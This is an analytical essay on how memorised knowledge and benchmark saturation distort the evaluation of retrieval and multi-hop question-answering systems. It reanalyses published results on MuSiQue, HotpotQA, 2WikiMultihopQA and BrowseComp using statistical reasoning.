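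*From RAG to Memory* also includes 124 questions from LV-Eval with some keywords and phrases replaced to limit this kind of leakage. Llama 3.3 70B answered 4.0% of them correctly closed-book, compared with about 37% on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. The best retrieval method with the same reader got only 9.7%, so the questions were evidently hard even with documents, and the low closed-book score does not measure how much the replacements helped.

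### Reversed and reworded questions

Fang and colleagues used the reversed questions to test whether models read the documents or repeat memorised answers. GPT-4o rewrote each question to contradict the original, and the models were allowed to answer "I don't know". Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the HotpotQA questions, which the researchers took as a sign that it relied on memory.

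A model could make the same mistake by reading carelessly. Suppose a reversed question asks which currency people have never used where Billy Giles died. The paragraphs still lead from Giles to Northern Ireland and the pound sterling, so a model that overlooks "never" will answer "pound sterling" without having memorised anything. Some reversed questions may also have been so awkward that the original answer was still reasonable.

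The results fit careless reading better than memorisation. If the test measured memorised answers, the models with the highest closed-book scores should have repeated the original answer most often. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had the two highest closed-book scores on HotpotQA, but they repeated the original answer least often, in 18% and 13% of cases. Claude 3 Haiku is an exception, with a high closed-book score and a high rate of repeating the original answer. Overall, the stronger models seem to have noticed the change in the question more often, regardless of what they remembered.

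The rewording test changed each question's wording but kept its meaning. On HotpotQA, seven of the nine models did worse on the reworded questions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, three did worse, two stayed the same and four did better. Claude 3 Haiku and Phi-4 improved on both datasets, and Phi-4 gained 17 points on 2WikiMultihopQA. Memorised wording can't explain an improvement. Perhaps the new wording was clearer or led the models to answer in a form that the scoring program accepted. If such effects can raise a score by 17 points, they can presumably also lower one, so the drops of 3 to 12 points on HotpotQA are weak evidence of memorisation. Gevers and colleagues' results on WinoGrande support this interpretation, because paraphrases lowered scores there even though memorisation had little effect.

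Better reading probably doesn't explain Qwen3's lead over GPT-4o on the original 2WikiMultihopQA questions. With documents, the 8B and 32B Qwen3 models both scored 83% on those questions, and GPT-4o scored 72%. On the reworded questions, the 8B model fell to 50% and the 32B model to 58%, while GPT-4o stayed at 72%. It would be surprising for a model with 8 billion parameters to read well enough to beat GPT-4o by 11 points and then lose 33 points when the wording changed.

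Fang and colleagues conclude from drops like this that newer models such as Qwen3 leak much more than their predecessors. But if the Qwen3 models had memorised the answers, they should also have done well with the documents removed. They scored 27% and 28% closed-book on 2WikiMultihopQA, hardly more than the Qwen2.5 models' 24% and 28%. More likely, Qwen3 had trained on similar questions. The dataset's questions follow templates, so a model trained on many of them could learn what each template means and which facts to look up. Rewording would remove the template, and the model would have to work out the question afresh. Another possible explanation is a problem with how the researchers ran or scored Qwen3.

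Fang and colleagues flagged a question for repair if DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, could answer it closed-book, gave the original answer to the reversed version, or failed the reworded version. They flagged 61% of the MuSiQue questions, 71% of HotpotQA and 81% of 2WikiMultihopQA. These rates are much higher than any closed-book score in *LastingBench*, and the flagged questions probably include many that are simply hard. The paper describes failure on the reworded version as leakage only if the model answered the original correctly. The published algorithm leaves out this condition, so it would also flag questions that the model could not answer in either wording. This could affect many MuSiQue questions, since even GPT-4o, given the documents, got only about half of the originals right.

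## When scores stop telling systems apart

GLM-5.1 answers more than half of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions correctly without documents, yet the dataset still separates retrieval methods. Ming and colleagues tested seven methods with GLM-5.1 as the reader, and the methods' exact match scores ranged from 64.8 to 85.4. Knowledge leakage had raised the lowest score a method was likely to get but left plenty of room above it.

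A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the highest attainable score that they no longer separate systems. This can happen without leakage. Even a test about invented people would be useless for comparing systems if all of them found the right paragraphs and read them correctly.

### How quickly benchmarks saturate

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to its ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable but far from the ceiling, they call it stagnated. They measure saturation with an index between 0 and 1:

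S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, roughly how much that difference would typically vary by chance. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated by this index, with a value of 0.7 or more.

That is probably too many. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if each test had √n questions instead of n. MuSiQue's 2,417 validation questions would count as 49. Suppose the top five systems on MuSiQue ranged from 55% to 65%. Calculated from all 2,417 questions, that gap would be about seven standard errors and very unlikely to be chance, but the index would be 0.36, which they class as moderate saturation. When they used the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18%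 stayed in the same class.

The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling. The top model is then at the ceiling by definition, so in practice the index measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other.

Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were already highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Akhtar and colleagues considered several properties together, age and the number of test questions predicted saturation most consistently. The effect of test size is partly built into the index, since more questions give a smaller standard error. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

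Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. This would not be surprising for a multi-hop benchmark, because a private test set hides the questions but not the Wikipedia articles they are based on.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a faster decline, in which tests meant to challenge models for years become saturated within months. It also gives a less worrying reason why scores cluster: the top models have become similarly good. In March 2026, the best models from four companies were within 22 points of each other on Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. With a 22-point gap, the higher-rated model should win about 53% of the time. A harder test might not separate such models much better.

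### MuSiQue's real ceiling

Even a perfect reader would not score 100 on MuSiQue, because some of its questions are ambiguous, some reference answers are wrong or too narrow, and some sets of paragraphs lack a fact needed to answer the question.

The human scores give a rough idea of the ceiling, at 78.0 F1 for the most common of three crowdworkers' answers and 88.6 for the best of the three. The crowdworkers found the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 93.9, so they probably lost most of their points on the answers themselves. Trivedi and colleagues also measured the crowdworkers' agreement with each other at 84.1, higher than their 78.0 against the reference answers, which suggests that some reference answers are wrong or oddly worded. But the agreement score is probably inflated, since each answer had two others to match. With only 125 questions, chance could also move the human score by about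 seven points either way.

Two groups have since looked for missing facts. Bänziger and colleagues checked 2,066 MuSiQue validation questions and found that 312 of them, or 15%, contained at least one link that no gold document supported. The share in 2WikiMultihopQA was 1.4%. When they dropped the affected MuSiQue questions, their own system improved on every measure.

In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) checked whether retrieved passages were enough to answer each step of a question. They ran a retrieval system on all 2,417 validation questions and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Even when the system had found the gold paragraph for a step, the model rated the passages insufficient in 18.3% of cases. In one example, the answer to a step is a character's name, which the gold paragraph never gives. The model agreed with human annotators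 on 92% of a sample of 200, and most of its mistakes were answerable steps marked unanswerable, so the real figure may be somewhat lower.

If 18.3% of all steps had this problem independently, about 41% of MuSiQue questions would have at least one such step. That is far more than Bänziger and colleagues found, and since people scored 78, some of those questions must still be answerable. A reader can often guess what a paragraph leaves out, or supply it from memory. Similarly, a model that already knows the missing fact can answer questions that the documents alone don't support, so leakage can raise the attainable score on MuSiQue.

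*Hi-Q* reports a test of its system on 634 MuSiQue questions with more reliable annotations. The system's F1 was 61.9 on these and 57.2 on its full sample of 1,000. If the 634 came from the same sample, its F1 on the rest was about 49. Poor annotations evidently lowered its score somewhat, but most of its errors were on the questions with more reliable annotations.

Ambiguity, as in the question about Napoleon and Vienna, is harder to measure. *MARCH* (2025) used several language models to label MuSiQue's training questions as ambiguous or not. Those labelled ambiguous averaged 2.44 hops, and the others 2.07. The whole training set averages 2.34, so if nearly all the questions got a label, the models must have called about 70% of them ambiguous, which is hard to believe. Still, it seems plausible that longer questions are ambiguous more often, since each hop is another chance for a description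 to fit two things.

Missing answer variants further lower the maximum achievable score, even when scoring accepts the alternatives MuSiQue lists, as it does in *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026). *PRISM* (2025) examines 181 MuSiQue answers that failed exact match and finds that the system had retrieved all the gold paragraphs in about 53% of cases. *PRISM* attributes these failures to the reader model, but some of the answers may have been right and worded differently, or right where the reference was wrong.

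A realistic ceiling for answer F1 on MuSiQue is probably in the 80s, though the audits' results differ too much to narrow it down. In Ming and colleagues' comparison, their own system, LLM-Wiki, has the highest answer F1. It turns the documents into linked pages that the model can search and read. LightRAG, which retrieves from a graph of entities and topics, comes second.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
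|---|---|---|---|
| LightRAG | 81.9 | 84.7 | 65.9 |
| LLM-Wiki | 83.9 | 91.1 | 73.9 |
| Human score | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Human upper bound | 91.8 | 89.0 | 88.6 |

LLM-Wiki scores about the same as people on HotpotQA, and on 2WikiMultihopQA it has passed the human upper bound, so that bound is not a real limit. On MuSiQue it is four points below the human score, but the samples differ. LLM-Wiki's may be easier because it is the first 500 questions in the file, which may all have two hops. *Hi-Q*'s system scored seven points higher on two-hop questions than on its full sample. With a similar difference, LLM-Wiki would score about 67 on the usual mix of questions, leaving more room for improvement than the table suggests.

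### How large a difference has to be

If a system answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 60% accuracy, the standard error is 1.5 points on 1,000 questions, 2.2 points on 500, and 1.0 point on MuSiQue's full validation set. This is consistent with results from Bänziger and colleagues, who tested their system on three random samples of 1,000 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA. Each of the system's scores varied by about one point around its average.

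The difference between two systems' scores has a larger standard error than either score. If each system answered its own random sample, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points with 1,000 questions each and 3.1 points with 500. To be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, the difference would have to exceed about 4.3 points with 1,000 questions each, or 6.1 points with 500.

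LLM-Wiki's lead meets this standard on two of the three datasets. Its exact match score is 8.4 points above LightRAG's on MuSiQue and 9.0 points above on 2WikiMultihopQA. On HotpotQA the lead is only 2.8 points, or 14 questions out of 500. LightRAG's 3.6-point lead over the next best baseline on MuSiQue is also too small to be convincing.

The standard is too strict here, because the systems all answered the same questions. Most questions are easy or hard for every system, so they don't help tell two systems apart. A paired comparison uses only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. Suppose LLM-Wiki and LightRAG disagreed on 30 HotpotQA questions, with LLM-Wiki right on 22 and LightRAG on 8. Chance would rarely produce such a lopsided split. If they disagreed on 100 questions, split 57 to 43, the lead would still be 14 questions, but it could easily be chance. The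 published averages don't show how many questions the systems disagreed on.

Mo and colleagues used a paired test of this kind, McNemar's test, and found that a 3.7-point improvement on the full MuSiQue validation set was very unlikely to be chance. *Hi-Q* uses a different paired method, which resamples the questions thousands of times and recalculates the difference each time. Its smallest lead over PropRAG, a graph-based method, was 3.2 points of F1 on 1,000 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA. A lead of that size could easily have been chance if each system had been tested on different questions, but with pairing, chance alone would produce a result like this only about 0.3% of the time.

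Even paired comparisons can't resolve very small differences. With a trained rule for deciding when to split a question, *Hi-Q*'s system scored 0.3 points lower in exact match on 1,000 MuSiQue questions, and the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 1.5. An improvement of one or two points on a sample of this size is therefore weak evidence of a better method. These calculations also leave out differences in prompts, which matter when the scores come from different papers.

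### Do altered questions separate systems better?

Leakage can shrink the score differences between retrieval systems long before their scores reach the maximum. If a reader model answers half the questions from memory regardless of which documents it receives, the retriever can affect only the other half, and a 10-point difference between two retrievers shrinks to about 5.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the hidden differences between systems with a method called SeedRG, described in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*. They judge a benchmark by a model's accuracy without documents, which should be low, and by its gain in accuracy when it receives the gold documents, which should be high.

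SeedRG starts with an existing question and its documents. GPT-4o-mini maps how the entities are connected, then replaces each entity throughout the question, documents and answer with an invented one of the same type. For example, a question about the nationality of the Hurlingham Reggae Band's lead singer becomes one about Mellow Vibes Harmony, and the answer changes from "Italian-Scottish" to "Galician-Welsh". SeedRG then checks that the connections have not changed. A model tries to answer the new question three times without documents. If it succeeds even once, SeedRG discards the question and tries other replacements.

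Liu and colleagues altered questions from three datasets and compared four retrieval systems on the original and altered versions. They used 74 questions from HotpotQA, 100 from QASC (a multiple-choice science test), and 70 from a dataset they call 2WikiMultihopQA in some places and WikiHop in others. They did not test MuSiQue. Three of the systems, HippoRAG, OG-RAG and GraphRAG, organise the documents into graphs or similar structures, while SemanticRAG retrieves the passages whose meaning seems closest to the question.

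| Reader | Questions | No documents | Gold documents | Lowest and highest of the four systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | original | 0.500 | 0.838 | 0.838–0.865 |
| GPT-5 | altered | 0.014 | 0.432 | 0.297–0.473 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | original | 0.459 | 0.932 | 0.865–0.959 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | altered | 0.135 | 0.730 | 0.608–0.716 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | original | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.703–0.797 |
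| Gemini 2.5 Flash | altered | 0.041 | 0.514 | 0.378–0.541 |

The alterations clearly reduced leakage. Across the three datasets and three readers, accuracy without documents fell by between 67% and 97%.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that the altered questions reveal differences between retrieval systems that the original ones hide. The GPT-5 results on HotpotQA fit this well. The best and worst systems were two questions apart on the original set and 13 apart on the altered one. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the reader, the gap grew only from seven questions to eight.

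On WikiHop, by contrast, the alterations narrowed the gap between the best and worst systems, from 13 questions to 7 with GPT-5, from 13 to 6 with Claude and from 12 to 10 with Gemini. The original questions separated the four systems better than the altered ones did, even though they leaked heavily, with GPT-5 answering 63% of them without documents.

In Liu and colleagues' tables, HippoRAG beat OG-RAG and GraphRAG on the original HotpotQA and WikiHop questions with all three readers. On the altered HotpotQA questions, it merely tied with GraphRAG when Claude was the reader. These results don't support the paper's claim that HippoRAG consistently beats both systems on the altered questions and that the original benchmarks hide this ranking.

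A wider spread is also not necessarily more informative. With 74 questions and accuracy around 40%, each score has a standard error of almost six points. If their errors were independent, the best and worst of four equally good systems would differ by about 12 points on average. But the systems share a reader and a set of questions, so their errors overlap and chance would produce a smaller spread. GPT-5's 18-point spread on the altered questions therefore probably reflects some real differences, but chance may have widened it considerably. Liu and colleagues generated the altered WikiHop questions four times, and the best and worst systems stayed the same. This is decent evidence that the ranking is stable on WikiHop, but they did not repeat the check on HotpotQA, where a stable ranking matters more to the case for SeedRG.

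The fall in accuracy with gold documents is a more serious problem. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 0.838 to 0.432 on HotpotQA, although the altered questions were supposed to be as difficult as the originals. The second measure, the gain from gold documents, hides this drop. It rose from 0.338 to 0.418, but only because accuracy without documents fell even further.

Some drop is expected because GPT-5 can no longer fill gaps in the documents from memory. Suppose that on the original questions it could do so half the time, in line with its accuracy without documents. The documents alone would then have been enough for about 68% of those questions, still far above 43%.

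The replacements may have damaged some questions, for example by changing a name in one sentence but not in the next. Liu and colleagues found no factual inconsistencies in the altered questions, but they counted an inconsistency only when a model gave a confident answer that contradicted the documents. A model with no training data about Mellow Vibes Harmony will answer "I don't know" even if the documents contradict each other, so the contradiction isn't counted.

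Damage can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude answered 73% of the altered questions when given the gold documents, so most must still have been answerable. GPT-5 may have refused to answer when the documents looked odd, or the scoring may have rejected more of its answers.

Questions can be altered without damaging them. *REALHOP* (2026) contains 790 altered MuSiQue questions whose answers are newly coined names. Two people checked 100 of them against the documents, with a third settling disagreements, and accepted 98. A similar check of SeedRG's 74 HotpotQA questions would show how many of GPT-5's 42 failures when given the gold documents came from flawed questions.

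## What a score gain shows about retrieval and reasoning

Suppose system B beats system A on MuSiQue by ten points, a gap too large to be chance. The usual conclusion is that B is better at finding documents or reasoning over them, but this follows only if the questions require their documents. If they do, all correct answers except a few lucky guesses must come from the documents, so B can only have gained by finding more of the evidence or using it better.

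If the premise is false, a correct answer can also come from what the reader learned in training. B's reader may have learned more than A's. Even if both systems use the same reader, B may draw on the reader's training more often, or give it fewer passages that lead it away from an answer it had already learned.

### When the better system has a newer reader

Ming and colleagues ran LLM-Wiki and an ordinary dense retriever, which returns the passages whose meaning seems closest to the question, with two readers. These are the F1 scores on MuSiQue.

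| Reader | Dense retrieval | LLM-Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3 | 60.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 61.1 | 73.9 |

With either GPT-4o or GLM-5.1 as the reader, LLM-Wiki scored more than ten points higher than dense retrieval. Comparing results from different readers can hide or exaggerate that advantage. Dense retrieval with GLM-5.1 scored slightly higher than LLM-Wiki with GPT-4o. LLM-Wiki with GLM-5.1 beat dense retrieval with GPT-4o by 23.6 points, but about half of that gap came from the reader.

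The half of the gain that came from changing the reader may not be due entirely to memory, since GLM-5.1 may also be better at reading passages. On HotpotQA, where both models probably know many of the answers, changing the reader raised the dense retrieval score by only 2.3 points.

A model's knowledge can also get in through the index. GLM-5.1 wrote the wiki pages that both readers used, and Ming and colleagues found that some contained facts their sources did not support. These made up 7.2% of the errors detected in the MuSiQue wiki. If GLM-5.1 had added to the page on Giles that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, GPT-4o would have read that as if it came from a document. The researchers' system looks for and repairs such additions, so the effect is probably small.

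Research on memory for AI agents has a similar problem. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) found that a deliberately simple retrieval system matched published memory systems on three standard benchmarks when they all used the same reader. The designs performed differently when the agent had to act on what it had stored. The benchmarks had therefore missed real differences between the designs, and had also shown differences that did not come from the designs.

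### Separating what the reader already knew

With the same reader in both systems, a gain must come from something else in the system. To see how large it is on questions the reader could not already answer, let k be the share of questions the reader answers closed-book, r the share of those it still gets right with documents, and u its accuracy on the rest. Then

score = k × r + (1 − k) × u

Every method in Ming and colleagues' main comparison used GLM-5.1 as its reader. Scored by exact match, GLM-5.1 correctly answered 186 of the 500 MuSiQue questions (37.2%) closed-book, 250 (50.0%) with dense retrieval and 317 (63.4%) with LLM-Wiki.

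If the reader still correctly answered all 186 questions it could answer without retrieval, dense retrieval added 64 correct answers on the remaining 314 questions (20.4%), and LLM-Wiki added 131 (41.7%). On this assumption, LLM-Wiki's lead on those 314 questions was 21.3 points, compared with the published 13.4, so leakage made its advantage look smaller. Leakage also made dense retrieval look better than it was, because three quarters of its correct answers were to questions the reader could answer without retrieval.

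Some of the 314 questions can also be answered at least partly from memory. Exact-match scoring will have marked some correct closed-book answers wrong, and on other questions GLM-5.1 may have needed documents for only one step of the chain.

LLM-Wiki could also make up to 15 tool calls per question, while dense retrieval searched once. When Ming and colleagues limited LLM-Wiki to one search of the same wiki, its F1 fell to 60.1, about the same as dense retrieval. When they let the model search repeatedly but replaced the wiki with ordinary passages, it scored 66.9. The wiki evidently helped only when the model could search repeatedly.

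*RARE* (2026) makes this kind of split for each question, recording whether GPT-5 Mini could answer without retrieval and whether the top ten results contained all the evidence. Retrieval raised accuracy by 33.40 points in the domain where it helped most, but by only 7.12 points on general Wikipedia text, because the model already knew much of what the retriever found there.

### When documents spoil a known answer

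The calculation assumed that a reader never loses a correct answer when it receives documents, which is unlikely. For example, a passage about a different Billy Giles could lead a reader to abandon "pound sterling". The table shows how the LLM-Wiki result changes if each system keeps only some of the known answers.

| Known answers kept by dense retrieval | Known answers kept by LLM-Wiki | Dense retrieval on the rest | LLM-Wiki on the rest |
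|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 20.4% | 41.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 26.3% | 47.6% |
| 80% | 95% | 32.2% | 44.7% |
| 64% | 100% | 41.7% | 41.7% |

If both systems make the reader miss the same share of the questions it could answer without retrieval, the gap stays at 21.3 points. If dense retrieval makes it miss more, the gap shrinks, and it disappears if the reader still answers 64% of those questions correctly with dense retrieval and all of them with LLM-Wiki. In that case, LLM-Wiki would be no better on the questions the reader could not answer without retrieval, and its higher score would come only from causing fewer errors on the others.

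A loss of 36% is conceivable. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 74 questions it had answered correctly from memory. Even with clean retrieval, the model moved away from the correct answer in 37.8% of cases, though the sample is small and the rate is surprisingly high. *M4-RAG* (2025), which tests models on questions about images, found that they kept 95–100% of their correct answers when the retrieved text was relevant and 40–60% when it was poor.

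Dense retrieval probably returned poor passages more often than LLM-Wiki did, so it probably spoiled more answers. The real gap on unknown questions is therefore likely to be somewhat below 21.3 points. Spoiling fewer answers still benefits users, and may well result from better retrieval, but the published averages combine this benefit with success on questions the reader could not answer before. Ming and colleagues could separate the two by counting how many of the 186 known questions each system got wrong.

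### The case for an older reader

*Hi-Q* defends its use of an older reader, GPT-4o-mini, by arguing that the model's memory should help every method about equally when they all use the same reader. This reasoning fits a formula in *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026), in which the chance of a correct answer through retrieval is the chance of finding the evidence times the chance of using it correctly. For a fixed model, only the first factor depends on the retriever.

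An older reader also limits how much spoiled answers can distort a comparison. GPT-4o-mini answered only 13.1% of the MuSiQue questions correctly without documents. With documents, *Hi-Q*'s system scored 45.0 in exact match and PropRAG scored 37.7. For spoiled answers alone to explain that 7.3-point lead, the share of those correct answers lost with documents would have to be 56 percentage points higher for PropRAG than for *Hi-Q*'s system. For LLM-Wiki, which used a stronger reader, a difference of 36 points was enough.

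The same memorized knowledge may help some methods more than others. PropRAG calls the reader once per question, after the search. *Hi-Q*'s system calls it 5.7 times on average, to rewrite queries, split questions and answer the parts, and each call can draw on memorized knowledge.

GPT-5 supplied bridge entities from memory when it rewrote *Hi-Q*'s queries, which shows how this can happen. For the Giles question, a model could search for "currency of Northern Ireland" before any passage had mentioned Belfast. The retriever would then find the right paragraph on currency, and even a direct measure of retrieval, such as the share of gold documents found, would rise because of the reader's memory. GPT-4o-mini presumably supplies entities from memory less often, but *Hi-Q* does not report how often.

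A bigger objection is that results with an old reader may not carry over to current models. *Hi-Q* repeated its comparison using two other readers, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table gives exact match scores. IRCoT, from the MuSiQue team's 2022 paper, alternates between reasoning and searching, and Self-Ask has the model write its own follow-up questions.

| Dataset | Method | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
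|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | *Hi-Q* | 45.0 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| MuSiQue | PropRAG | 37.7 | 41.5 | 32.2 |
| MuSiQue | IRCoT | 31.9 | 31.2 | 34.4 |
| MuSiQue | Self-Ask | 29.2 | 33.9 | 37.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | *Hi-Q* | 64.5 | 70.3 | 66.3 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | PropRAG | 60.2 | 65.6 | 54.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | IRCoT | 40.9 | 68.6 | 52.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Self-Ask | 32.6 | 64.9 | 66.0 |

*Hi-Q*'s system came first every time, which is good evidence that its advantage does not depend on one reader model. The ranking of the other methods changed with the reader. Self-Ask was last of the four on both datasets with GPT-4o-mini and second on both with Qwen3. On 2WikiMultihopQA, PropRAG beat IRCoT by 19 points with GPT-4o-mini and lost to it by 3 with Llama. Some of this variation is due to formatting, since Self-Ask's F1 with GPT-4o-mini on 2WikiMultihopQA was 58.7, far above its exact match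 of 32.6. Still, a developer who chose between PropRAG and IRCoT using the GPT-4o-mini results might have chosen wrongly for Llama.

*Hi-Q* also reports results with a newer reader, the 2026 model Qwen3.6-27B, searching MuSiQue's complete collection of passages. Its system still led at least one competitor, scoring 47.9 against 41.2 for PyRAG, which answers by writing and running a program. Without a closed-book score for that model, though, it's unclear how many of the answers needed retrieval.

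The fixed older reader is a sound choice for comparing retrieval methods, but it is less useful for estimating how much any of them would add to a model that people use now. To measure that, researchers have to test the current model with and without documents.

### Requiring the system to cite its evidence

*Hi-Q* includes another control for memory. On the 634 MuSiQue questions with more reliable annotations, a stricter version of the system had to support every answer, including intermediate answers, with a document. It scored 47.6 in exact match, compared with 47.5 for the normal version, and its F1 was 0.2 points lower. If the normal version had been getting many answers from memory with no document to support them, the stricter rule should have lowered the score.

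This is decent evidence that the supporting documents were usually present, but a model can answer from memory and then cite a document that happens to contain the answer. The control also covered only *Hi-Q*'s own system, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader, so it does not show whether the competing methods relied on memory as much, or how GPT-5 would have performed under the same rule.

In a separate test, the researchers altered 50 MuSiQue questions so that the documents no longer answered them, and the system declined to answer 49. This suggests that it usually doesn't answer when the documents lack the evidence. However, the alterations probably also made the questions unanswerable from memory, so the test may show little about whether the system would decline when its memory could supply an answer.

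### Search agents that already know the answer

Search agents, which browse the web over many steps, have the same problem on a larger scale. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines it on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 OpenAI questions meant to require long searches. The researchers first tested models without tools, counting a question as correct if any of four attempts succeeded. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp this way. Across six models and four benchmarks, these closed-book scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%.

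This measure is generous because it counts a question as correct if any of four attempts is right. A model that scored 44.5% could have an average accuracy anywhere from 11% to 44.5%. The prompt also told the models to give their best guess when uncertain. Even 11% would be high, though, for questions that are supposed to need extensive browsing.

The researchers then gave the models a search tool but removed the documents that supported the answers. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with a fixed document library, and kept only irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help answer the question. They measured the percentage of questions each model answered correctly at least once in four attempts.

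| Model | No tools | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did worse with this search tool than with no tools. To explain why, the researchers traced the key information in each search query to where it first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result, and the share rose above 60% later in the search. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

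*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents often guess an answer from memory and then search for confirmation, which it calls "intrinsic knowledge dependence". When nothing confirms the guess, the search goes astray.

### Were the agents relying on memory or misled?

The fall from 26.1 to 6.2 is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it looks. Agents that trusted their memory could have ignored the useless results and still scored about 26. On average, they kept at most a quarter of the answers they could give without tools, so something made them abandon or withhold the rest.

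The hard negatives are a likely cause. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions it could answer from memory. With wrong text in the prompt, it got only 20–32% of them right, about the same loss as in the BrowseComp experiment. *RAGStress* (2026) also found that several models scored lower with corrupted documents than with no retrieval, and that models with more knowledge were not reliably more resistant to the corruption.

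*IRB* (2026), however, found that models that had the correct information tended to prefer it to wrong retrieved text, and that reasoning models handled bad retrieval better than others. The models in *LiveBrowseComp* are much stronger than Qwen2.5-7B, so they might be harder to mislead.

The prompts may also explain part of the fall. Without tools, the models were instructed to make their best guess, but the default search prompt included instructions to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that suspected the right answer but withheld it because it found no support would have followed the search instructions. This would count as a failure in the table, though many users would prefer it to an unsupported guess.

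The query analysis is better evidence that the models' own ideas guided the search, though some of those ideas may not have come from memory. A model can infer a promising search term from the clues in the question.

A simple extension would help separate the explanations. The researchers could remove the hard negatives too, leaving only irrelevant documents, and use the same instruction about guessing in both conditions. If scores then returned to about 26, misleading documents or the prompt would be the likely cause. If they stayed near 6, the idea that agents need their guesses confirmed would look much stronger. Counting wrong answers and refusals separately would also help. For now, misleading documents seem at least as good an explanation of the fall as reliance on memory. Whatever the result, the closed-book scores are enough to show that a BrowseComp score reflects both knowledge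 and searching.

### A test built on the last 90 days

To reduce the role of memory, the same researchers built a new benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before they built it. The facts come from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes, and the researchers filtered out widely reported events. One question gives the theme and the two production companies of an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026 and asks for its title.

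Other people then tested each question, and the researchers dropped it if any of three solvers found the answer within 30 minutes or if checkers could replace all the recent pages with older ones. No model scored above 2% closed-book. With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, averaged over four attempts, and each scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp.

A separate group of people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This suggests that the new questions are not simply harder, and it supports the researchers' view that the models had lost an advantage that people never had. On BrowseComp, the models also finished many questions after a few steps, as one would expect if they were checking a likely answer they already had. These short searches mostly disappeared on the new questions.

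Memory can't be the only cause of the drop, because the model with the highest closed-book score on BrowseComp did not lose the most points. That model, MiniMax M2.5, led by a wide margin but lost 32 points, about the same as GLM 5.1 (34) and Kimi K2.6 (31), which had scored little more than half as much without tools. How well the search tool covers recent pages may also contribute to the drop.

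*LiveBrowseComp* also claims, on thin evidence, that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance on the new one. The rank correlation with BrowseComp was 0.74 for the new test and 0.87 for BrowseComp's Chinese counterpart, a difference that could easily be chance with eleven models. The same three models led both BrowseComp and the new test, and most of the reordering comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which was last on BrowseComp and sixth on the new test. Without it, the rank correlation between the two, calculated from the published scores, is 0.92.

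### What would count as evidence of reasoning

Researchers can check which gold documents a system found instead of inferring better retrieval from a higher score. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* did this for an agent that answers MuSiQue questions. The researchers kept the reader, retriever and documents the same and added a running list of unanswered sub-questions to guide the search. Out of 1,000 questions, the number the agent answered incorrectly after missing a required passage fell from 382 to 234.

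The number of wrong answers fell only from 551 to 533, though the paper's accuracy table implies a fall to 498. More of the remaining errors came from stopping too early or from mistakes with evidence the agent had found. So a large improvement in retrieval can barely raise the final score, and a higher score can come from something other than retrieval.

Correct intermediate answers are better evidence of reasoning than finding the right documents, because they show whether a model can get each step right. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) extended MuSiQue questions to four hops, with at least one step requiring some mathematics, and supplied the answer to every step. Its multiple-choice tests gave models no documents. When models had answered all four steps correctly as separate questions but had to answer the full question immediately, they got only about 60% right. Letting them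 write out their reasoning added 21.9 points, but it added nothing when they had failed three of the steps.

However, a model that answers the steps correctly when asked separately may not use them to answer the full question. A more informative test of the Giles question would have the system state "Belfast" and "Northern Ireland" while answering, and would grade those answers too.

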